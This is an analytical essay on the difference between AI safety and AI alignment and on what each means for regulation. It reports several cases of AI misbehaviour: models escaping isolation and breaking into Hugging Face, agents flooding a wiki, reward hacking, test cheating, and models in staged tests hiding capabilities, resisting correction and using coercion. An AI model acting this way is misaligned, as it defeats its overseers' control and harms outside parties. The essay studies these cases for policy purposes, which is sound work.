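# AI Safety and AI Alignment: The Difference, and Whether Regulating One Addresses the Other

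## What "AI safety" and "AI alignment" mean

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the cause. AI alignment is narrower, and refers to how closely what an AI system pursues matches what people meant it to pursue. Journalists, companies and even researchers often use one term when they mean the other. This does little harm in conversation, but it can cause serious problems in law because a rule may address one kind of danger and not another.

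A criminal might break into an AI company's servers, copy its best model and use the copy to write software that locks up a hospital's records for ransom. Or the company might give the same model a routine job on its own computers, and the model might break into another organisation's network because something there would help it finish. Better security on the company's servers would stop the first attack but not the second. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, mention recent headlines of both kinds, about terrorists trying to turn language models into weapons and about AI agents hacking governments.

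### Models, weights and where harm comes from

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input (a question, a photograph, the contents of a screen) into an output. Developers train it rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, then repeatedly feed it examples and adjust the weights to improve a score. For a language model, the score at first measures how well the model predicts the next word of a text. Later rounds often reward answers that people rate highly. Once training ends, the weights are for practical purposes the model, a set of files that anyone with enough computing power can copy and run.

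Anyone who steals the weights therefore has the whole model. This also means that a developer can own every number in a model and still not know what the model will do. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger (2026), a machine-learning researcher who was a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, compares training to teaching a dog tricks with treats. He uses the comparison to explain that it is hard to tell what goals a system has learned, because developers reward behaviour and the goals are whatever the rewards happen to produce.

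Harm from such systems usually comes from misuse, malfunction or misalignment. In misuse, a person uses the system for a harmful purpose, as the hospital's attacker did. In a malfunction, the system attempts the right task but fails. *What is AI alignment?* (Jones, 2024), an introduction for students, gives the examples of medical systems that make dangerous recommendations and house-price algorithms that led to large financial losses. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended, and may do so very competently. Jones's examples include medical image classifiers that look for rulers instead of signs of disease, and chatbots that tell people what they want to hear.

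Jones uses words like "pursues" and "tries" for what a system appears to be optimising, judging by how it might choose between different actions, so they need not imply an inner life. In his example, developers reward a system for solving mazes, and every maze in training happens to have its exit in the bottom right corner. The system learns to head for that corner. In a maze with the exit somewhere else, it still navigates well, but it goes to the bottom right corner and gets stuck there.

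Researchers call the maze case a failure of inner alignment, because the developers rewarded the right thing but the system learned the wrong goal. Outer alignment fails when the reward itself is wrong. For example, if developers want truthful answers but reward answers that human raters like, they may get a model that produces plausible falsehoods with invented citations.

Malfunction and misalignment can look alike from the outside. A model may give a bad answer because it can't do better, or because it can but is doing something else. Jones points out that rephrasing a request often gets a much better answer from a language model with the same weights, so a first failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Some problems also fall into more than one category. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, and the model obeys them.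 Jones counts this as a security problem (an attacker can extract secret data), an alignment problem (the developer meant the model to follow other instructions) and a governance problem (nothing deterred the attacker).

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. The break-in by the company's own model is a small example. Concern about a much larger one, a system that people can no longer stop, drove much of the early research.

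### Intentions and values

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a system as intent-aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. His stereotypical example of a misaligned system is one that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Because the definition depends on what the system is trying to do, an assistant that books the wrong hotel because two hotels share a name is still intent-aligned. An assistant that chooses a hotel because it earns a commission there is not, even if the user likes the room.

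Value alignment means that the system acts in accordance with a set of values, which may differ from anybody's instructions. Krueger distinguishes this from following instructions by what people ask of the machine. A translation app only has to translate what people give it, and nobody expects it to share their values. An agent that acts on its own initiative has to guess what its owner would want next, so it needs a much fuller grasp of the owner's values. If the agent's own values are slightly off, the owner may not get the chance to take back the power he handed over. Krueger thinks today's agents still work mostly like tools that wait for the next command, and that this will change because having them wait is a nuisance.

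His definition of intent alignment, that "the AI behaves as intended", is looser than Christiano's. Read literally, it would make the wrong hotel an alignment failure. Elsewhere in the same post he is stricter, and says that alignment concerns only what the system wants, not what it can do. Such inconsistency is common. Jones lists ten rival definitions from researchers and companies, and several of the companies' definitions combine different meanings. OpenAI's covers both human values and human intent, and IBM's also includes helpfulness, safety and reliability.

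Krueger adds two cautions that apply to any of these definitions. First, alignment comes in degrees, no system has ever been perfectly aligned, and nobody knows how much alignment is enough. Second, a system can be aligned without anyone having assurance of it, meaning evidence good enough to justify the claim.

### The safety measures nearest to hand

Most current proposals for making AI safer, in law or in company policy, draw on a short stock of measures:

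- Testing. Developers or outside bodies probe a model, ideally before release, for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, though it has no legal power to make companies share their models.
- Filters. Software around the model, or training within it, blocks requests and answers that would help someone do harm.
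- Weight security. The developer guards the weights against theft and unauthorised copying.
- Incident reporting. The developer tells a public authority when a system has caused serious harm or come close to it.
- Liability. Courts make whoever is responsible pay for the damage. Under negligence a defendant pays only after failing to take reasonable care; under strict liability the defendant pays for the harm regardless of care.

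Laws that demand such things often apply only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It also matters whether each rule covers internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model it built, often before any public release. The model in the second opening case, for example, had no customers.

### How the words moved

Krueger writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026) that a researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. His two posts are a useful guide to how the use of these terms changed, although older texts complicate his account in places.

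Krueger dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015, though the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was already writing about "AI safety engineering" in 2011. Krueger interprets the adoption as an attempt to make worry about human extinction respectable by bundling it with more modest aims, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is the well-known paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which does much of what he describes. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. It argues that accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, and that such scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

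"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Rewarded for an office free of messes, it disables its own vision so that it won't find any. While trying out mopping strategies, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper sorts such accidents by their cause: the designer gave the robot the wrong objective, the designer had the right objective but could not practically check it often enough, or the objective was right but the robot learned badly from its training. Accidents in this sense include both misalignment and ordinary malfunction.

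The paper by Amodei and colleagues also narrowed the term "AI safety", a point Krueger's account omits. They supported work on privacy, security and fairness, but treated these as a separate class of problem. Their use of "AI safety" would have excluded a criminal's misuse of a stolen model. Others soon broadened the term again. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a later survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that included monitoring and the effects of AI on wider systems.

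For a while, people also spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Krueger disliked these terms, partly because they assumed that the threat to human survival was far off and partly because they grouped research on fairness and accountability, usually called AI ethics, with research on car crashes, when the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. There is also some evidence of a divide between ethics and safety as a whole. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The divide is less strict than that figure suggests, since about half of the researchers with at least two papers had published work matching keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller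 also found that the two fields disagree about "alignment" itself. Safety researchers tend to treat it as a problem of control, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the system's objective represents.

The field first used "alignment" to name the problem of a system's goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of machines smarter than people, published one of the first definitions in December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) reserves the word "aligned" for "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". According to a contributor to the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI changed "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" in its drafts between 23 October and 20 November that year.

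It is less certain who thought of the word. One participant in that discussion recalled that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested it to MIRI, but when another asked Russell at an event, he said he had not coined it. Russell did use the phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay. The forum post *Resolved: who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the later usage from that essay, through MIRI's staff, to Christiano in 2016. Christiano still preferred "AI control" then, but later renamed his blog "AI Alignment". A newsletter and a research forum adopted the word in 2018.

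MIRI's definition fits Krueger's claim that people introduced "alignment" to pick out the hard technical problem behind the risk of extinction. Russell's usage fits it less well. In an essay on Edge, he warned of misaligned machines more capable than humans, but he gave a "much more immediate reason" for the research: domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good deal of the human value system. So nearly from the start, "alignment" also covered the everyday machines whose inclusion supposedly diluted "safety".

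The meaning of "alignment" shifted again with GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, and it did not follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user did best to type a short list of fruits with their French names, put "apple" at the end and let the model continue the pattern. Krueger explains that the model already had the ability, and alignment techniques turned it into a product that people could use without such tricks. A problem that many AI researchers had dismissed as silly became a practical one almost overnight. Many researchers came to use "alignment" more loosely to mean "getting LLMs to do what we want" (LLMs are large language models), where the older sense was getting them to *want* to do what we want. A model can meet the looser standard while people are watching it and still fail the older one.

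When Krueger wrote his doctoral thesis in 2021, he observed that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work against extinction. By 2026, he says, "AI safety" had again become shorthand for concern about extinction, while also covering a larger set of concerns.

By then governments had begun to drop the word "safety". In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would focus on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said in the announcement that the institute's work would not change. In June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement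 from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticises "censorship and regulations" and promises attention to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In December the international network of these bodies also removed "safety" from its name, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

Krueger attributes the "rebranding as 'AI security'" to politics, saying that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry had tied "safety" to "wokeness" in order to dismiss it. The British remark about bias and the American one about censorship are consistent with that, though neither government gave it as the reason, and only the British body of the three adopted the word "security". The new word draws attention to enemies and criminals, the people in the first opening case, but it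 need not exclude the second case. Ten days after the British renaming, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government told Parliament that risks might come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves".

Suppose a law prevented the theft of every frontier developer's model weights and made developers pay for any damage their models did. Would a misaligned model still be dangerous? Or suppose alignment research succeeded, and every model tried to do what its developer or user wanted. Would safety rules still be needed?

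## Is alignment a part of safety?

Both questions assume that a system can be aligned without being safe, or safe without being aligned. Most researchers would agree, because they consider alignment only one branch of safety. Others define one or both terms differently, and some of their definitions would change what a regulator asks a developer to prove.

### Alignment as a branch of safety

The common view is that safety is the goal and alignment is one of several ways to reach it. The show notes for *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), a Brain Inspired podcast episode about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability), call AGI safety "a wide net that encompasses AGI alignment". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) lists alignment alongside robustness to unfamiliar conditions, transparency and bias reduction. Roytburg and Miller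 describe alignment as one of the interventions that grew out of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", along with control (constraining harmful behaviour) and interpretability (examining the inside of a model).

A system with the wrong goal can do harm, so correcting its goal is one way to prevent harm. Other ways include stopping the system from acting on that goal.

Lin and colleagues also limit "safety" to unintended harm and use "security" for protection against deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, reveals whether noise has garbled it during transmission. But an attacker who alters the text can compute a new checksum, so preventing this takes a secret key. Likewise, they think safety rules should emphasise testing before release, while security rules should require cybersecurity standards and incident response.

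One difficulty with the common view is that a lot of alignment research has little to do with harm. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that share the name:

- Task reliability. A system is misaligned to the extent that its work falls short of the most competent work possible.
- Social judiciousness. A system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
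- Takeover avoidance. A system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world.

A vision model that writes more accurate captions is better aligned in the sense of task reliability. Jha and colleagues think it most plausible that the ideal of task reliability has no threat model, meaning no account of where harm would come from. If so, much of what researchers publish as alignment is product improvement and not part of safety.

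Alignment may even work against safety. People who worry about misinformation want chatbots to make fewer false statements, but those who worry about an AI takeover may object, because a model with a better grasp of the facts, including facts about its own situation, could be better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues propose this as a question for experiments and have not measured the effect.

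Other researchers draw no boundary between alignment and safety. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey, counts 32 papers that define alignment as safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests even when users try to trick the model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) adopts a definition of "backward alignment" that includes monitoring and governance controls that limit the harm from imperfectly aligned systems. The common view holds only if "alignment" keeps its narrower meaning, which covers the system's goals but not external controls on the system.

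### Any work that reduces harm

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, alignment research is part of safety when researchers do it to prevent harm rather than to sell a better product. Research on algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation also counts, though safety organisations have often treated these subjects as outside their field.

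This still leaves out research that is not naturally about harm, such as work on whether a powerful institution's use of AI is legitimate, on justice for people an AI system has already hurt, and on new forms of political representation that AI might make possible.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against two narrower definitions. One limits AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems. But most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and under this definition that work counts only if one assumes its lessons will carry over to future models. Only researchers who already accept the definition state that assumption, so two teams could run similar experiments and only one would count as doing safety work. The definition also hides the causes that catastrophic risks share with other harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making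 instructions because of the text its developers trained it on.

The other definition makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much technical work fits this description. But they object to requiring all AI safety work to use engineering methods, because that would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. They also see nothing in traditional safety engineering comparable to harm from autonomous agents.

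Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that so wide a field need not neglect catastrophes. They say work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but could still earn priority on its merits, though they suspect it would not. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should be open to work with no stated link to extinction.

Their comparison favors their own definition. They imagine three research communities, one for each definition, and the community that follows theirs is almost certain to come out ahead because it chooses projects solely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. A real funder would have to compare a documented bias in lending software with an unprecedented event whose probability nobody can measure, and people may want a narrow field in order to protect research on the unprecedented event from that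 comparison. Jha and colleagues raise a different concern, calling Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unifying safety and ethics research premature because progress for one group may be a setback for the other, as with the more truthful chatbot. Giving both groups the same name wouldn't settle whose goals should take priority when they conflict.

### Alignment as a requirement

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) denies that alignment is a subset of safety. System requirements state what a product must do to satisfy the people who want it. Khlaaf treats value alignment as one type of system requirement because human values and intentions are among the things people want satisfied. Safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, and engineers have to work on that even when the system meets all its requirements.

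She gives the example of a self-driving car changing lanes. The system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for its next turn. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared (a change of about seven kilometres per hour every second). A car that cuts in front of a van to reach its exit, forcing the van driver to brake harder than this limit, has met the system requirement and done what its owner wanted, but it has broken the safety requirement. Making the car follow its owner's wishes more closely would not prevent this.

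Khlaaf argues that risk assessment and oversight would still be necessary even if developers tried to write the van driver's interests into the car's values, because complex systems that meet well-intentioned specifications still produce hazards that nobody explored. She thinks that equating safety with a system doing what it was intended to do has allowed AI developers to "abdicate safety".

But Khlaaf's own definition of safety undercuts part of her conclusion. She says safety must also cover "failures arising in an attempt to meet said intent", and inner misalignment is one such failure. The developers of the maze-solving system had a good requirement, but the system learned to head for the bottom right corner. In a car, a wrongly learned goal would be a hazard, just as a faulty brake would be. So an aligned system may well be unsafe, as Khlaaf says, but work to prevent misalignment can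 still be safety work.

She acknowledges that her method also has trouble with general-purpose models. Safety engineers judge a product against the conditions in which people will use it, and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for this to be tractable. She proposes borrowing the "operational design domain", a description used for self-driving cars of the specific conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. This would suit a system that reads X-rays, but such a description would be much harder to write for an agent that its owner can send anywhere on the internet.

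### Safety against human values, and without them

A system is sometimes called "aligned" when it has a plausible ethical code, can apply it to nearly any action, and acts on it. Some philosophers argue that safety is a separate goal from this kind of moral alignment, that the two can conflict, and that safety should then come first. For example, a hospital system whose code is to save as many lives as possible might let one patient die so that his organs can save five others. It would be following a recognisable moral theory, but it would be too unsafe to use. A system can also be safe without being moral, as a chess program is.

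It makes sense to call a system unsafe if it would do something terrible on principle, though one might object that the harm is justified if the system's moral code is correct. To rely on that objection, people would need to know that the code was correct, that training had instilled it, that the system could apply it to the case at hand, and that the system's shortcuts were sound where a full calculation would take too long. If each of these had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance of all four would be about 66%, which is a poor basis for letting a machine do something terrible.

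Limits on harm are hard to write too. A ban on any action that might kill someone would forbid driving an ambulance. A ban on actions above some probability of killing someone would allow it, but would give no guidance when every available action exceeds that probability. The conflict is also specific to moral alignment. If the hospital intended its system never to sacrifice a patient, then the system that did so was not intent-aligned.

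In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) want to make AI safe without aligning it to human values. People disagree about morals both within and between societies, and Kornai and colleagues expect that reconciling their ethical systems would take decades, if not centuries. They also doubt that alignment would last, because a machine that keeps improving gets better at avoiding constraints imposed from outside. They would rather base safety on the machine's reasoning, which should improve as well.

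Kornai and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that any agent that acts with purpose and reasons rationally must respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own, or contradict itself. In 2019 Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised his argument in a theorem prover, a program that checks or finds logical proofs. Kornai and colleagues hope that a machine capable of carrying out this proof would behave safely out of logical necessity. Meanwhile, they would keep experimental systems in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, with theorem provers as their only tools.

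Kornai and colleagues admit that much of this is still a research plan. A checked proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it doesn't make a machine act on the conclusion. They give the example of cheesecake, which people eat while knowing that they shouldn't. If a machine combines a logical component with one trained to maximise a score, its designers have to decide which component overrides the other. Kornai and colleagues have no settled answer, so they propose experiments.

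Most people would call respect for others' freedom and well-being a human value. A machine that reliably acted on Gewirth's principle would therefore be value-aligned in the ordinary sense, though its designers would have got the value from a proof rather than from asking people. Until the proof makes a machine act this way, the sandbox provides the safety.

### Aligned or not, harmful or not

Harm alone cannot establish that a system was misaligned, according to Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. An aligned system may do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may do none. If people decide what they intended only after seeing the result, they can describe almost any failure as unintended, and "misalignment" stops explaining anything. Großmann compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Alignment likewise needs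 a target that people fix in advance. With such a target there are four possibilities:

| | Little or no harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | A translation app translates a menu accurately. | A model explains unfamiliar software to a user, who then breaks into it. |
| **Misaligned** | A game-playing agent runs up points and never finishes the race. | Models under test break into another company's systems. |

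The aligned but harmful case is adapted from Großmann. The misaligned and harmful case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The top right and bottom left cells both contain cases. They would be empty if alignment meant safety, as it does in the 32 papers, which is a good reason to distinguish the terms. The table also shows how the branch view and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view fit together. Safety work moves cases from the right column to the left, while alignment work moves them from the bottom row to the top and improves safety only when they also move left.

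The game-playing agent that Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite is a 2016 example from OpenAI. The agent learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It found a place where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them without ever finishing the race. The designers wanted the agent to race, but it only collected points. Nobody was hurt, because the boat existed only in the game.

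Today's language models do similar things. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes more than 100 test solutions that METR judged to be cheating. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) ran a contest called the Misalignment Bounty for clear, reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. They received 295 submissions in about five weeks and gave awards to nine. Since the entrants were looking for misbehavior, these numbers are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use, but the examples show that misalignment can be demonstrated without anyone getting hurt.

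A misaligned system may be harmless because its actions have no consequences outside a game or a test, because it is too weak to do damage, or because someone has confined it. Each of these conditions can change while the system's goal stays the same. Weakness tends to disappear as models improve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that these agents could have started a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. Confinement makes a system less useful. An agent with no outside access cannot book a flight or repair a server, so its owner has a reason to loosen the restrictions.

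Some misaligned systems have done little harm even on the open internet. In September 2026, researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Calcalist reported that the company also conceded there was no established standard for what developers should disclose. The damage was slight because the wiki was nearly abandoned, but the same behaviour would have been a serious nuisance on a site that people relied on.

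But some harmless cases are more worrying than others. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Musheno warns against conflating forms of misalignment that differ in urgency. In staged tests, models have hidden their capabilities, resisted correction and used coercion. Musheno adds that studies had not shown released models to have a lasting objective incompatible with human control. Still, a model that hides its abilities deserves more attention than a boat going in circles, even if neither has hurt anyone, because hiding abilities makes tests less reliable.

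### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) propose a way to tell which misalignments deserve concern. They consider the usual definition too broad. If every unintended bad result counts as misalignment, then the combustion engine is misaligned, because its inventors did not intend climate change, and all technology is unsafe.

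They call misalignment "strategic" when the system changes the world while maximising its reward, and "agnostic" when the system only learned how the world is and its use later led to a bad result. Netflix's recommendation system learned from data what viewers liked, and binge viewing emerged after its launch, so any harm from binge viewing counts as agnostic misalignment.

For a strategic case, they imagine a fleet of self-driving cars that keep learning on the road. The cars are rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving close to the legal speed and driving smoothly, but their designers forgot to reward them for carrying people. One day all the cars stop and the passengers get out in confusion. The cars then lock their doors and drive off at exactly the legal speed, scoring very well because nobody is aboard to disrupt the plan.

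The formal version uses a verifier, a function that takes a sequence of world states and returns 1 if the sequence is aligned with human interests and 0 if it isn't. A system's behaviour is δ-aligned if the verifier returns 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. A reward is aligned if every policy that comes within ε of the highest possible reward is δ-aligned. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues read the existing literature as setting both ε and δ to zero, so that no policy that earns the highest reward may ever lead to catastrophe. They relax this by having the system learn in a "buffered environment", such as a simulator. A learner is non-strategic if the behaviour it learns in that environment is δ-aligned there.

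The paper then proves two theorems. The first is that learning from a fixed set of data is non-strategic, because the system's answers don't change which examples it gets. The second concerns systems that learn by trial and error in a simulator. If people watch log(1/ν)/δ simulated runs, a policy that fails at a rate above δ has at most a probability ν of having every run judged acceptable. With ν at 5%, ruling out a failure rate above one in a hundred takes about 300 runs, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million.

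The second theorem assumes that people can recognise a bad run, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that they always can. They imagine a chatbot that is rewarded for making people happy and finds that people are happier when they are less intelligent. It could take a generation for anyone to notice the decline in intelligence. They offer no check based on test runs for trial-and-error learning in the real world, because the runs themselves could be dangerous. They call this kind of learning categorically unsafe.

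The first theorem is weaker than it looks. The verifier in the proof receives the examples but not the system's answers, so it would approve any answers. The medical classifier that detected rulers instead of disease would pass. It could miss a patient's cancer without changing the world to raise its score. Khlaaf would call that a safety problem, and so would Harding and Kirk-Giannini.

Strategic misalignment can also be harmless. The racing boat did no harm, though it manipulated its simulated world for points much as the cars manipulated their passengers. Distinguishing strategic misalignment from other kinds is most useful for predicting what happens as systems improve. A better optimiser finds more ways to get its reward without doing what people wanted, so a strategic misalignment that is harmless today may become harmful. It starts to matter for safety when the system can act outside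 its buffer.

In 2020, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw danger in a product that is built from data, released, and then improved by trial and error in the real world. Language models are now also built from data and then improved by trial and error, though developers can do much of the trial and error on their own computers. This reduces the danger only if the buffer between those computers and the real world holds, and OpenAI's buffer failed in July 2026.

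### Where the definitions change the rules

Some of these disagreements are about terminology. A regulator deciding whether a system may leave its sandbox doesn't need to know whether Gewirth's principle is a human value. It also doesn't matter much whether an agency treats alignment as part of safety or as a separate category, as long as someone checks for wrong goals and for the hazards a system can pose even when its goals are right.

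Khlaaf's distinction matters because it changes what evidence a developer has to submit. Suppose a company shows that its delivery robot does what its owner asks 99.9% of the time. A regulator who equates safety with alignment could approve the robot on that evidence. Someone who agrees with Khlaaf would ask where the robot will operate, whom it might hit there and how badly it could hurt them.

Auditors' tests depend on which meaning of "alignment" they use. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between these meanings. An auditor might therefore check a model for demographic bias when the concern was whether it could copy itself to other computers, or the other way round. Two auditors could both certify a model as aligned without running any of the same tests.

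Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, a safety agency would also consult researchers on bias and privacy. Lin and colleagues' distinction would lead to separate rules for accidents and attacks, which works only if a government writes both sets. For example, cybersecurity standards that protect a model from outsiders would not have kept OpenAI's agents off the German wiki. A regulator persuaded by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would restrict training by trial and error among the public before it had caused any harm.

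A law that requires a report only after serious damage would miss misaligned but harmless cases such as the wiki incident. Großmann notes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and METR count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm, and a reporting rule could do the same. But the rule would then cover every agent that cheats on a test, and the regulator would receive a great many reports of harmless cases like the boat going in circles. It might be more workable to require a report when a system acts outside the environment its developer assigned to it.

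## How an aligned system can still do harm

If every model tried to do what its developer or user wanted, OpenAI's agents would probably have left the German wiki alone. A law that ensured this would be worth having, but harm could still happen in several ways. The person or institution giving the orders may want something harmful. Several obedient systems may interfere with each other. And a system that is only partly aligned may be just good enough for its developer to release.

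### Serving a harmful owner

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls the simplest case the "bad principal" problem. A principal is someone on whose behalf another acts, as a lawyer acts for a client. If the principal of an AI system wants to misuse it, better alignment makes things worse, because the system becomes more useful to him and, since it is less likely to go wrong, less risky to use. One of the paper's examples is a totalitarian government that uses AI systems for mass surveillance.

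Alignment helps prevent misuse when the person misusing a system isn't its principal, which is often the case. Guest and colleagues define alignment by what the developer intends. OpenAI doesn't want ChatGPT to explain how to build a bioweapon, so a model better aligned with OpenAI will refuse more such requests. By contrast, OpenAI had trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some.

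Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to write software that compiles dossiers on individuals from Malian phone companies' data. Anthropic says it banned every account tied to the surveillance operations it found. Mali's government eventually ran the platform locally with other models.

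When the consultant used Claude, the principal in Guest and colleagues' sense was Anthropic, and a model better aligned with Anthropic might have refused to help him. A government that runs a model on its own machines is much closer to being the principal itself. If it has the weights, it can also retrain the model. Guest and colleagues cite researchers who removed most of a language model's safety features for a few hundred dollars, using consumer-grade computers. Once those features are gone, any improvement in alignment techniques helps the government.

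Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes its cases as the most notable ones rather than typical misuse, so we can't infer from the Mali case how common such projects are. But none of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, which suggests that rules for only the most capable models would miss some of these projects.

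The rules that address a bad principal are limits on use, such as criminal penalties for unlawful surveillance, and access controls, such as licences for developing powerful models or restrictions on publishing their weights. Some proposals would regulate use instead of alignment. Criminal penalties do little against a government that writes the criminal law, so in a case like Mali's most of the protection has to come from access controls. Alignment can't replace either kind of rule, because it makes a system carry out its principal's wishes but doesn't determine who should be allowed to become a principal.

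### Would a system with good values refuse?

Someone who favours value alignment will answer that all of this is a problem with intent alignment, because a system with decent values would refuse to build the dossiers no matter who owned it.

Models do sometimes refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The plan included using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints that appeared to come from foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

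OpenAI found memes and hashtags online that matched the report, but hardly anyone had looked at them. The most popular meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The user said that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within a few days. Those removals may have hurt the campaign more than the refusal did.

A refusal prevents harm only if the user has no good alternative. Value alignment would have stopped the campaign only if every sufficiently capable model had refused, including models that people can download and retrain. Ensuring this would itself require some control over who can build or modify such models.

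Someone also has to choose the values. The officials behind the campaign presumably thought that silencing their government's critics was legitimate, and a model that shared their values would have helped them. Appealing to "human values" in general doesn't settle which values to choose, since many societies have approved of slavery. Krueger suspects in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that if developers choose, the result may owe more to competitive pressure than to what people care about. A law requiring value alignment would therefore have to specify the values or say who chooses them, and people would need a way to contest the choice. A model with good values can't replace these institutional rules, because people would first have to agree on which values are good.

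Even then, the model would have to recognise what it was being used for. A request to combine two telephone databases can look like ordinary programming, and a well-meaning engineer might do it without asking what the result was for.

### Serving an institution

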